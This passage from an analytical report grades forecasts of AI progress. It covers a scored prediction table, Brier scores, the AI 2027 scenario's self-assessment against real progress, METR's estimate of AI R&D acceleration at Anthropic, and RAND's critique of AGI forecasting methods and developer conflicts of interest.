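| By early 2026 | Experts in the Safety Report: even odds of 75% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030 | 2030 | A model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026, so probably too slow |
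| May 2026 | Clark: 30% chance of AI that builds its own successor by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | 2027 and 2028 | Cannot be scored yet |
| August 2026 | Altman: a system he would call AGI this year | End of 2026 | Due this month; depends on Altman's own judgement |

The verdict on Musk comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, an online collection of scored forecasts, which notes that AI's uneven abilities make his claim hard to evaluate. The same collection scores as false a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. (These are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward.)

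A forecast with a probability needs a different kind of score. The Brier score is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored

$$(0.023-1)^2\approx 0.95$$

and the AI experts about 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored 0.25. A single question can't show that a group is badly calibrated, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But it was an expensive mistake for anyone who relied on the panel.

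Panels have both overestimated and underestimated AI. The forecasters who were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found that forecasters overshot on benchmarks, though it advises the group as a whole not to change its views much as a result. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make the more aggressive benchmark forecasts. A government therefore can't correct an expert forecast just by adding or subtracting a few years.

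The claims of White House officials who played down AGI in August 2025 are harder to score. David Sacks was right at the time that no company was pulling away from the others. *AI 2027* had put the leader three to nine months ahead, far more than the gap its writers later found. But the officials' claims could also be read as saying that progress had levelled off, which was wrong, since METR's time horizons roughly quadrupled over the next six months.

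### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* makes many specific predictions, so it is unusually easy to check. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, even though each extra detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

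AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast AI has improved with how fast it improves in the scenario. A score of 1 means that the real world is on schedule, and the overall score was about 0.65. If that pace continued, an event that the scenario places $T$ months after its publication in April 2025 would come after

$$\frac{T}{0.65}\ \text{months.}$$

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between roughly 21 and 33 months after publication. At a slower pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

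The predictions behind the overall score varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5% rather than the predicted 85%.

The writers graded themselves, so their choices deserve some scrutiny. They averaged by category, partly because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute. A simple average would have given a more flattering 75%. The score for time horizons is 1.04 if they use a central run of their 2025 model and 0.66 if they use the curve they published, which contained an error. They were open about this, but ideally someone else would have found the error before so many people read the scenario. In August the group raised its overall estimate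 to between 70 and 90% of the predicted pace.

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues found that the acceleration METR had measured at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. They estimate that AI has raised the overall pace of progress 1.7-fold. *AI 2027* has AI speeding up software research alone by 1.9 times at the end of 2026, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms normally become three times as efficient, the required speed-up in algorithms, $s$, is given by

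$$\frac{\ln 4.5+s\ln 3}{\ln 4.5+\ln 3}=1.7,\qquad s\approx 2.7.$$

That is well above 1.9. But at the low end of METR's range (1.3-fold overall, with 80% of the gain due to AI), $s$ falls to about 1.6, which would put Anthropic slightly behind the scenario. So *AI 2027* could be too slow or too fast on this measure.

METR's central estimate surprised even people with short timelines. In August, Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the group's, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. Company insiders seem to have been closer than outside modellers on this question, but insiders can also forecast changes too early, as Amodei did with code.

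### RAND's assessment of the methods

Sarma and colleagues at RAND consider AGI forecasting an immature field. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it, and success on short-term questions about benchmarks may not carry over to AGI. They cite an analysis of 95 older AI predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past forecasts that had failed. A single team usually builds each influential forecasting model, and outsiders rarely try to reproduce the results.

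They rate trends in compute and investment, and the general shift towards earlier dates, as robust signals. They rate specific dates and forecasts of economic impact low. These ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts AGI.

The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates seems a bit generous. Surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved in the same direction, but Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they may share mistakes. Nor does a past shift justify expecting another. If a forecaster's current probability $p_t$ already reflects everything they know, they should expect tomorrow's to be the same on average:

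$$E[p_{t+1}]=p_t.$$

A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters responded too slowly to the evidence, but it doesn't justify choosing an even earlier date without new evidence.

Sarma and colleagues also worry about how closely developers are involved in measuring their own progress. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of both only when OpenAI announced a new model's results. This arrangement is a reason for some caution about the FrontierMath result in the table. The model Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed from the one it released. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

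METR comes closer to this than most, but it still depends on developers for access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted parts. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

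Forecasts can also change what they predict. An optimistic forecast attracts money and researchers, which may bring AGI closer. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a schedule that chip companies tried to keep. OpenAI's target for an AI research intern probably guided work inside the company in a similar way, so meeting it is better evidence of OpenAI's ability to carry out a plan than of its ability to predict the wider field.

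A forecast meant as a warning can help prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development, but they want people to slow it. If Congress adopted Amodei's waiting period and no such system appeared in 2027, critics could call the forecast wrong, while supporters could credit the warning. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which would reduce this problem. A forecaster could publish one date for development at full speed and another for a specific slowdown, and outsiders could score whichever one applied.
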